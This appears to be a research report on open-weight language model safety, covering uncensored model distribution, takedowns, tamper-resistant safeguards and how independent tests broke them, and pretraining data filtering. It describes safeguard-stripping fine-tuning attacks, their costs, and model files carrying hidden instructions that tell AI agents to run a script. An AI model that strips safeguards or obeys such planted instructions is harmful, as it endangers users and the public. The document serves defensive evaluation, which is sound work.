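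A tag also doesn't show that anyone uses the model. Garcia and colleagues looked for use on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that integrate or recommend uncensored models. They classed 411 of these (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, while the others could serve either good or bad purposes. This is better evidence of use than a tag, but we can't tell from it how many people run the applications or what happens when they do.

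The absence of a tag is no reassurance either. A business that weakens its model by accident won't know to label it.

### Platform policy and takedowns

Hugging Face's content policy, which ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces, prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that answers everything doesn't clearly fall under either rule. Hugging Face can remove a model, make it less visible, ask the uploader to make it private, or restrict who can download it. Lin and colleagues found that the platform acted on uncensored models only after users reported them.

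In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other altered models by the same creator stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 that, according to the creator, refuses just 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed that model and not the others. It may have objected to the advertising more than to the model. That would fit the wording of the policy, but an uploader could get round a rule against advertising by changing the description.

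Takedowns probably have some effect. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and offering altered models to everyone. Garcia and colleagues found that new applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began as Ollama, a program with its own library of ready-to-run models, became more established, and before a new automated tool greatly increased the supply of altered models. This timing doesn't prove that easier access caused the growth, but it suggests that making these models harder to find would put some people off.

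Repackaging is also concentrated, since three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. Acting against those accounts would affect far more downloads than acting against the at least 1,055 people who make the originals, most of whom have published only one.

In 2025 the sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, deleted at least 50,000 image models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users reuploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The new copies had names like "Test model", and people needed a separate website to find the one they wanted. The takedown made the models harder for casual users to find, but anyone who knew where to look could still get these copies.

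For language models, Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, so removing an original often leaves copies online. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. The most popular models are therefore probably the hardest to remove. One of the three big repackaging accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues believe its 936 models survive as copies elsewhere, but they don't say how many they found.

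Replacements also arrive quickly. People published about 89 original altered models a month before the automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool's developer told NPR that he was working to keep it available if platforms start removing such models. Takedowns still seem worthwhile for models that people openly advertise for attacks, but a platform would have to keep doing them, and they don't remove copies already on people's computers.

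### Where cheap repair helps

Cheap repair is most useful to people who want a safe model but have lost its safeguards by accident. They have no reason to resist the repair, and if it costs a dollar they have little reason to put it off. The number of users matters as well as the number of copies. If one of the 999 cooperative holders runs a service with 100,000 users and the other 998 copies have one user each, that holder's $1 repair protects more people than the other 998 repairs combined.

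A company can also include repair in its checks before using a model from an unknown source, but it has to examine the file too. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that two contained a Windows trojan and the other three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. The names of at least four advertised them as uncensored or abliterated, so people looking for models without safeguards were an obvious target.

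Training a model to refuse again isn't designed to remove a trojan or a hidden instruction, so a careful company would first scan the model file and check the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt. It could then repair the model and test it with the template the company plans to use, since a repair that works in one prompt format may fail in another.

Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, but KIberblick found one of the files still available through Ollama on that date. Anyone who had already downloaded a model still had it. A developer who publishes a safety repair faces the same problem even when users want the repair, because a downloaded file doesn't update itself. Replacing the default download gives new users the repaired version, but existing users have to hear about the repair and install it.

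## Testing safeguards that claim to survive tampering

Developers can't restore safeguards to a copy whose owner doesn't want them, so some try to protect the model before release. They train it to make the safeguards expensive to remove, a property called tamper resistance. Several teams have reported success since 2024, but other researchers have broken most of the defences they tested.

### Training against simulated attacks

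Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR, in which the model practises against an attacker. They used it mainly to stop Llama 3 8B from giving out knowledge useful for weapons. They first added an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's handling of the hazardous material, then repeated these steps 750 times:

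1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. They measured how well the attacked copy handled the hazardous material.
3. They adjusted the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, and trained it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

In simplified form, the objective is:

minimise a × (danger remaining after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

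The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims. Calculating exactly how a change to the original would affect the attacked copy takes a great deal of computation, because the change has to be traced through all 64 steps. To avoid this, TAR assumes that the copy's weights shift by the same amount as the original's.

The safeguard's success depended heavily on how its training measured danger. Training the model to maximize the attacker's prediction error made that error rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, but it then fell again. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked throughout the simulated attack.

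They then tried up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The original Llama scored 70.5 percent on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25 percent. With TAR, it scored 28.1 percent before the attacks and an average of 35.2 percent after them. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over separate versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. TAR protected refusals much less. After tampering, the average attack success rate was 63.9 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

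### Disrupting harmful representations

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, took a different approach, called RepNoise. They tried to destroy the harmful information that ordinary safety training leaves in place, by pushing the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. The training loss has three parts:

loss = error on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful activity from noise) − β × error on harmful text

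The minus sign rewards the model for predicting harmful text badly. That isn't enough by itself, because the earlier layers can still contain the harmful information even when the final output is poor. Without the noise term, the defence failed against larger attacks.

The largest attack, which used 10,000 harmful examples, raised the undefended Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The version defended with RepNoise reached only 0.12 to 0.13. Training the model on 10,000 extra refusals instead gave no protection. Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise caused no loss of general ability.

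They also require a defended model to remain trainable on harmless tasks. This is sensible because a defence that made all further training harder would hinder repair and ordinary customisation as well as the removal of safeguards.

### Newer defences

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, wanted to avoid running a full simulated attack for every update. (Their method has nothing to do with Antidote, the repair method in an earlier table.) Their objective is:

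minimise over weights θ [ maximum over attacks A of harm(A(θ)) ], with the loss of ability at most ε

Among models that stay useful, they look for the one that does the least harm after the worst possible attack. Finding the worst attack exactly is impractical, so they train a second, smaller network to stand in for the attacker. It takes the model's internal activity on a harmful request as input and immediately produces a damaging adapter. They train the two networks in turns, the smaller one to do more damage and the model to resist it.

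Sanyal and colleagues did this on three Nvidia A6000 cards for models of up to 27 billion parameters, which makes it one of the cheaper defences to build. To test it, they fine-tuned ten models on data that was one-fifth harmful. The largest, Gemma 3 27B, then gave harmful answers 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 44.2 percent with ordinary safety training. They also tried 52 attacks, including some that don't involve fine-tuning. They report that the defence reduced utility by less than 0.5 percent. Their threat model sets no limit on the attacker's budget, although any actual test has to.

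In June 2026, a team mostly from Tsinghua University went back to simulated fine-tuning and made the attacks longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes their method, PATCHER. They attack a copy of the model for 300 steps and record the total change in its weights, δ. They then train the model to refuse both with and without that change:

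loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the model's error on safe answers to harmful requests. Suppose the attack moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.40, so δ is −0.10. If the defence training later moves that weight to 0.53, the team adds the same δ and tests the weight at 0.43 instead of running a new attack. They reuse each δ for up to 1,000 steps. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long with attack and defence running in parallel on separate GPUs. In the same comparison, TAR took 2.5 times as long as ordinary safety training.

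The team also derived a limit on how far the defender's updates can stray from the ideal direction. Leaving out smaller terms, it is:

η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, η is the size of each training step, and the other letters are constants that depend on the model and data. If those constants are all 1, a real attack of 2,000 steps and a simulated one of 300 give (2,000 + 1,700)η = 3,700η. Simulating all 2,000 steps lowers this only to 2,000η. Simulating longer attacks therefore helps the defender, but the guarantee still weakens as the real attack gets longer.

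PATCHER's main test fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. When the harmful examples resembled those in the defence training, attack success was 18 to 27 percent, compared with 39 to 59 percent for ordinary safety training. With harmful examples from another source, it was as high as 71 percent, compared with 76 percent for ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The model could still learn maths about as well as before, which was the paper's main measure of utility.

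The two newer papers disagree about the older defences. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sanyal and colleagues found that Booster cut harmful answers from 38.1 to 8.8 percent and that TAR cut them to 28.5 percent. In the PATCHER team's tests, Booster did no better than ordinary safety training and TAR did far worse. The models and attacks differed, and neither team had much reason to get the best out of a rival's method, so their rankings of these defences are weak evidence for or against them.

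### How small changes overturned two results

In the most careful independent test so far, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked the models that the TAR and RepNoise teams had published. Most of their attacks used about as much compute as the original attacks, so more compute doesn't explain the different results.

Qi, Wei and colleagues first repeated the original attacks with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. The original RepNoise evaluation had no randomness, so its developers had seen only one possible outcome of each attack. Over five runs, the most harmful RepNoise model in two of the three settings was almost as harmful as the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks on TAR failed completely and that a third brought biology accuracy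 to about 45 percent. When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, the most successful run of each passed 60 percent.

Replacing the developers' own training code with widely used software made the attacks more reliable, as did small changes to the training setup. Even before any attack, the first published TAR model still had the knowledge: it scored about 25 percent on the biology test in the standard format, but over 45 percent when the researchers used the normal chat format and read its whole answers.

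A second TAR model fixed that problem, but it often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Wider tests showed that both versions had lost far more ability than the original evaluation suggested.

| Test | Original Llama 3 8B | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
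| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (lower is safer) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

MMLU alone would show a loss of about 10 points but not the collapse in maths. The last row also shows a problem with the defence, since training the model to withhold weapons knowledge had weakened its ordinary refusals.

Both defences had hidden harmful information, much as refusal training does, although their developers had described them as removing or unlearning it. Training on 100 selected harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and the TAR model regained much of its biology score after training on material that its developers had wanted it to retain. If the information had been gone, training on unrelated data couldn't have brought it back.

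Qi, Wei and colleagues also found problems in how the developers tested and reported their results. About three-quarters of the RepNoise test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. For TAR, the headline figure was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with one dataset. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 27 percent and two raised it to 65, the average would be (26 × 27 + 2 × 65) ÷ 28 ≈ 30 percent. That average would make the safeguard look successful, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

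An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the revised version claims resistance to hundreds.

### The 2026 reviews

Two reviews that first appeared in May 2026 suggest that the problem is wider than TAR and RepNoise. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 defences and sorts them by aim. "Anchoring" defences, including TAR, RepNoise and AntiDote, are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let it learn but are meant to ruin its general ability in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

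They tested six of the 15 on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept the same attack going for longer rather than designing one for each defence, and measured harm and ability along the way. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongReject's scale from 0 to 1. In the strongest attack on Llama 3.1, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

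The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But Zephyr scored 0.43 on ordinary tasks at release with the defence, compared with 0.66 without it. In some other runs, the attack made the model harmful but also less capable. For example, the ability score of Qwen3 with VAA fell from 0.46 to 0.26 during the attack, which would deter anyone who needed a capable model.

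The evidence is limited because Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with one dataset, and the six defences they tested did not include TAR, RepNoise or AntiDote. Still, training for longer is about the simplest attack a defence could face, so failing this test is a bad sign.

In the other review, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), low-cost attacks raised success rates on defended models from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. These attacks involved no fine-tuning, the only threat that many of the defences address. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures on three other models and recommends testing models against several kinds of tampering before release. In TamperBench, all five models with extra defences became harmful under at least one attack.

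### How to judge a durability claim

Qi, Wei and colleagues offer a checklist for developers, and the later studies suggest some additions. An evaluator should check the following before relying on a claim that a safeguard survives tampering.

- Did the testers repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result? An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best model.
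- Did they vary the training setup, including the length of the attack, the data and the software? If the claim covers only some setups, it should say so.
- Did someone who understood the defence try to break it? TAR seems to have worked partly by making the start of further training unstable, and an adaptive attacker would look for exactly that sort of weakness.
- Did the tests include changes other than fine-tuning? Someone with the weights can choose the cheapest route.
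- Is the defended model still useful, and is the attacked one? The first question measures what the defence costs honest users, and the second what the attacker gains. Both need several tests, including maths, programming and open-ended answers.
- If the developer says that the knowledge is gone, does it stay gone when the question format changes or after training on unrelated material?
- Did the testers attack an undefended model in the same way? Without that comparison, a weak attack looks like a strong defence.

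The result should be a curve of costs instead of a pass or a fail. For each level of harm s, the evaluator wants:

C(s) = the lowest cost at which harm reaches s and utility stays above u

The cost includes failed runs, so an attack that costs $1.50 a run and works one time in five is counted as costing $7.50. An attack that leaves the model below the minimum acceptable utility, u, does not count as a success.

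If an undefended model reaches 50 percent attack success for $1 and 90 percent for $2, while a defended one needs $10 and $2,000, the defence has multiplied the attacker's cost by 10 at the lower level and by 1,000 at the higher one. A policy official could not learn either figure from a statement that the model "resists 500 steps of fine-tuning". Even a good curve of cost against attack success gives only an upper limit on the attacker's cost, because someone may later find a cheaper attack.

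### Which attackers the defences could deter

Defenders can fairly reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be worth having. Rosati and colleagues define a successful defence as one that requires more training than the attacker has the resources to do. Qi, Wei and colleagues agree that partial protection can be valuable if developers are clear about its limits, and compare it to the rating of safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which makes it useful even though a thief with a whole day could open it.

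The comparison with safes helps, but opening one safe doesn't open others of the same make, whereas one person who strips a model's safeguards can share the result with everyone. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-funded person willing to share a stripped model, not the average attacker's.

The budgets researchers have tested are tiny by that standard. The next table converts them into time on an H100, using the same speed and $3 per GPU-hour as earlier sections. The first two rows use compute estimates from Qi, Wei and colleagues, and the third assumes 500 tokens per example. The last three rows are for an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens.

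| Attack budget | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 10,000 examples | 3 minutes | $0.15 |
| TAR, the original attacks that Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated | 15 to 30 minutes | $0.75 to $1.50 |
| Zloczower and colleagues, full attack | 22 minutes | $1.10 |
| 1 percent of pretraining | 4,000 hours | $12,000 |
| 10 percent of pretraining | 40,000 hours | $120,000 |
| All of pretraining | 404,000 hours | $1.2 million |

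Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a significant share of the pretraining cost, since someone with that much money could train a model without safeguards. This is a reasonable limit on what any defence should have to withstand, but the largest of the TAR attacks in the table cost about $1.50, or one 800,000th of the $1.2 million pretraining cost. Many attackers could spend an amount between the two. A criminal group could find $12,000, and enthusiasts who want an unrestricted model could pool their money. A government could pay for the whole of pretraining.

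A defence that pushed the cost close to the ceiling would still be an achievement, even though it wouldn't stop a government. Few groups could pay that much, particularly for the largest models, and the training run might be big enough for regulators to notice. No published result comes near that cost.

At present, RepNoise might stop someone who tries one published recipe and gives up when it fails. It is unlikely to deter anyone prepared to run the recipe five times, at 15 cents a run. TAR might delay a similar attacker slightly longer. It also makes the model worse at maths and programming, and therefore less attractive to attackers, but this would drive away honest users too, so few developers are likely to accept it.

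AntiDote looks better on its developers' figures, and could plausibly deter casual attackers who use standard methods. But RepNoise looked equally good on its developers' figures, so relying on AntiDote would be unwise until an independent team has attacked it. PATCHER's results are more modest. Even in its developers' tests, the attacked models answered 16 to 71 percent of harmful requests, and an attacker could add more data or try again.

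PATCHER may be more useful to businesses that want to keep their safeguards. A company whose training data contains a few harmful examples won't keep retraining the model to make it misbehave, so a defence that halves the damage does some good. The developer would still need to test PATCHER on purely harmless data, since 100 harmless examples were enough to undo RepNoise.

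## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous material and tries to stop people from extracting it. Data filtering removes that material from the training data, so the model never learns it and can't provide it even if an attacker strips out every refusal.

### What the attacker has to supply

If a model only refuses, an attacker needs a few examples and a little computing. A filtered model adds another item to the bill:

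cost ≈ finding and checking the missing material + number of runs × cost per run

Adding missing knowledge also takes longer training runs than removing refusals. A hundred examples can make a model stop refusing because the same change in behaviour applies to every request. But training on one detail about a virus teaches the model little about the next, so the attacker has to supply nearly all the information they want to add.

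Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model doesn't seem to make it harder to teach the model to refuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of small models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models responded better to refusal training on medical questions than an unfiltered model did. This is some of the best evidence that cheap realignment doesn't imply cheap dealignment, because filtering makes dealignment harder without making realignment harder.

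Once somebody has taught a filtered model the missing material, refusal training would only hide the new knowledge, and the effects of current methods for erasing knowledge don't last. Downloading the original again is a better way to get the filtered model back.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The most detailed public test of filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data, and the others saw versions without text related to biological weapons. The filter had two steps:

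1. Llama 3.3 70B drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the hazardous topics. A plain text search then let through every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92 percent of the main training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it considered likely to be hazardous. This step is there to rescue harmless text, such as advice to cover your cough.

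The "strong" filter did not use the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage and 9.4 percent in a final stage with higher-quality text. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5 percent of documents there, because the classifier labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

Building the filter and running both steps on all the data took 2.62 × 10^20 operations. Training a model took 3.14 × 10^22, so filtering added 0.83 percent to the computation. The weak filter added 0.61 percent. A full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost roughly $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour.

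The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer correctly from the answer options alone. In a second version, they never show the model the options together and instead check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

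| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over the 25 percent expected from guessing on multiple choice, so "ignorance" is a little too strong. Their general scores barely changed.

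O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards like circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. A business that customises a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

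These models were small by current standards and had no chat training. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the public version of the biology test, and measured dangerous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made a filtered model fail these questions even with the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped a model from answering once it had been fine-tuned and given the abstract.

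In 2025 this weakness seemed tolerable, because anyone who could find the right document could read it themselves, and a model that read it for them seemed to add little. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he points out that he knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, an agent that can work from a document is useful to someone who already has it.

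He also worries that *Deep Ignorance* presented filtering too optimistically, and that companies now treat it as a robust solution. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. The experiments support only the weaker claim that teaching the model dangerous knowledge takes much more training than removing a refusal does.

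### What it costs to put the knowledge back

By the rule of 6, the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack took:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.26 × 10^19 operations

This takes about a thousand times as much computation as the 100-example run in the first section, but still only seven hours on one H100, which costs $21.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) instead use the recorded GPU time to estimate a cost of about $50 per run. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100, although their attacks reversed it only partly, since the attacked models never caught up with the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more for very little, so recovering the rest probably wouldn't cost much either.

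The data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues report that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and suggest that collecting good attack data might take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Dangerous material might be even harder to assemble than WMDP, which is a fairly harmless substitute for it. But the $200,000 includes writing the test questions, and nobody has measured how good the data must be for an attack to work. The cost of data is also part of F, so only the first attacker has to pay it.

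Maiwald and colleagues tested whether filtering can be undone when the missing data are available. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 H100-hours, less than half a percent of the pretraining compute, and would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour.

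The next table compares these results with the cheaper removals. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing post-training safeguards fail within several hundred steps, and the second row assumes 500 steps of the length they used. The first three rows assume a price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Safeguard | Parameters | Tokens of fine-tuning | Computing cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 8 billion | 250,000 | $0.02 | Refusals mostly gone |
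| Unlearning or circuit breaking | 6.9 billion | 15 million | $1 | Knowledge back |
| Filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 305 million | $21 | Knowledge partly back |
| Filtering, Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | $47 to $79 | Performance on viral proteins almost fully back |

Two other teams have found ways to make filtering more effective. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a mostly harmless document can contain a few harmful sentences. The model either reads the flagged tokens without learning to predict them or sees a placeholder instead. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, the token-filtered model took 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. With whole-document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, so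 filtering may be more effective still in larger models. Token filtering also withstood about ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by alternating normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, the unwanted subject. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If that factor also applied to the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the computing cost would rise from $21 to about $420. That figure is a guess, because the subject and the model size were different, but it suggests that a hobbyist could still afford the computing even with the best published improvement.

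### Why erased knowledge comes back

Unlearning is the usual alternative to filtering. The developer trains the model on everything and then tries to erase the dangerous knowledge. This method works on existing models, and the developer can try again if it fails. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who filters badly may discover the mistake only at the end of a long and expensive training run.

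But the erased knowledge tends to return. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a test to show that it was never removed. Suppose a developer erases 1,000 facts from a model, and a tester fine-tunes the model on 500 of them and asks about the other 500. If the model can answer those too, the tester can't have taught it the answers, so they must still have been in the weights. The paper cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which models recovered over 88 percent of the supposedly erased knowledge.

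Unlearning seems to disrupt the route a model normally takes to a fact without deleting the fact. A little training on related material rebuilds the route and makes the other facts that relied on it reachable again. Even unrelated, harmless training can do this, as it did with the RepNoise and TAR models. The 2026 paper argues that the minor components of a model's representations, the weaker patterns in its internal activity, matter here. Models treated with its unlearning method scored markedly lower on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after an attack, so some of the weakness may be fixable. Rathi and Radford are more pessimistic and think models aren't organised in a way that lets anyone remove one capability cleanly.

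The split test can also help check a developer's claim to have filtered a model's training data. If the model never saw the material, teaching it half the facts should do little to improve its knowledge of the other half, provided the two halves don't overlap much.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest public case of filtering for safety involves hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security-related text used in mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It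 removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions on an in-house test, in which the model gets three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working exploit. The model solved 90.5 percent of the tasks without the removal, and the released version solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

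So the new training had added 57.2 points, and the filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The filtering looks more effective if we count failures, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released model is still far better at writing exploits than its predecessor.

The small effect is weak evidence against filtering in general, because Moonshot started filtering late, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the start of pretraining. Maier's account mentions no filtering of the original pretraining data, so K3 presumably retained whatever it had learned about security from that data.

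Outsiders can check very little of this. To repeat the comparison, they would need Moonshot's test and the unfiltered version, and the company did not say how much data it removed. Moonshot published the weights in November, which let others measure the released model but not the effect of the filtering.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the model is the first with open weights to match Anthropic's closed model from June on three simulated computer networks. Neither model completed the hardest of the three. In July the US standards agency NIST had found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models on a different simulated network, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The tests differ, but their results are consistent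 with Moonshot's own figures, which show that hacking ability rose a good deal despite the filtering.

AISI's test didn't measure how much it would cost to restore the removed skill. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi ran as released, through an online service, so nobody had fine-tuned it to recover the skill. No public test has yet measured that cost. By the memory estimate used earlier, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight would need about 24 H100s, which rent for around $1,700 a day in total, and the attacker would also need suitable data. Most attackers probably wouldn't bother, because the model refused none of AISI's tasks, a successful run cost about $42, and a full recovery would add less than 10 points on Moonshot's test.

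### Which dangers can be filtered

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it worked for hazardous biology but has worked poorly for toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model doesn't need special facts to be rude or compliant, and it can learn both from almost anywhere. They also tested another team's models, which were trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to dealign than unfiltered ones.

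Even within science, the results are uneven. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole domains seems to give durable protection, but filtering niche topics hasn't. They also cite OpenAI's finding that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. It's hard to say why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed. In the protein models, most of the performance loss from filtering was on a single family of viruses, and performance on some other families barely changed. An average score could make a filter look protective even if it missed the cases an evaluator cares about.

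Hacking is about the least promising candidate for filtering. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, and both depend on understanding how programs work. Moonshot's model learned to write exploits as a by-product of learning to code. A stricter filter might have removed more of that ability, but it would eventually have started removing the programming skill that people want the model for.

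A more capable model that knows enough chemistry and biology might also work out some of the dangerous knowledge that was filtered from its training data. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has rightly judged harmless. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* were not capable enough to make such inferences, so their results can't rule out that stronger models could. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

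### What researchers and defenders lose

A filter affects everyone who uses the model. In Rathi and Radford's medical example, the token-filtered models answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Nobody proposes removing medicine from a real model, but a filter for dangerous virology would remove some knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and the general tests in *Deep Ignorance* weren't designed to detect that loss.

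Defenders have a similar complaint about leaving out security knowledge. A model that had never learned how attacks work would have been much less useful to Hugging Face for analysing the logs of the July attack. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. This is a good reason to keep some of the skill in the model, although we can't tell from it whether 81 percent is the right amount.

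The open-book weakness helps legitimate users. A laboratory that already has the relevant papers can put them in the prompt, and a filtered model will use them. An attacker with no expertise may not know which papers to look for. Filtering therefore probably hinders specialists less than novices, which is roughly what a developer would want.

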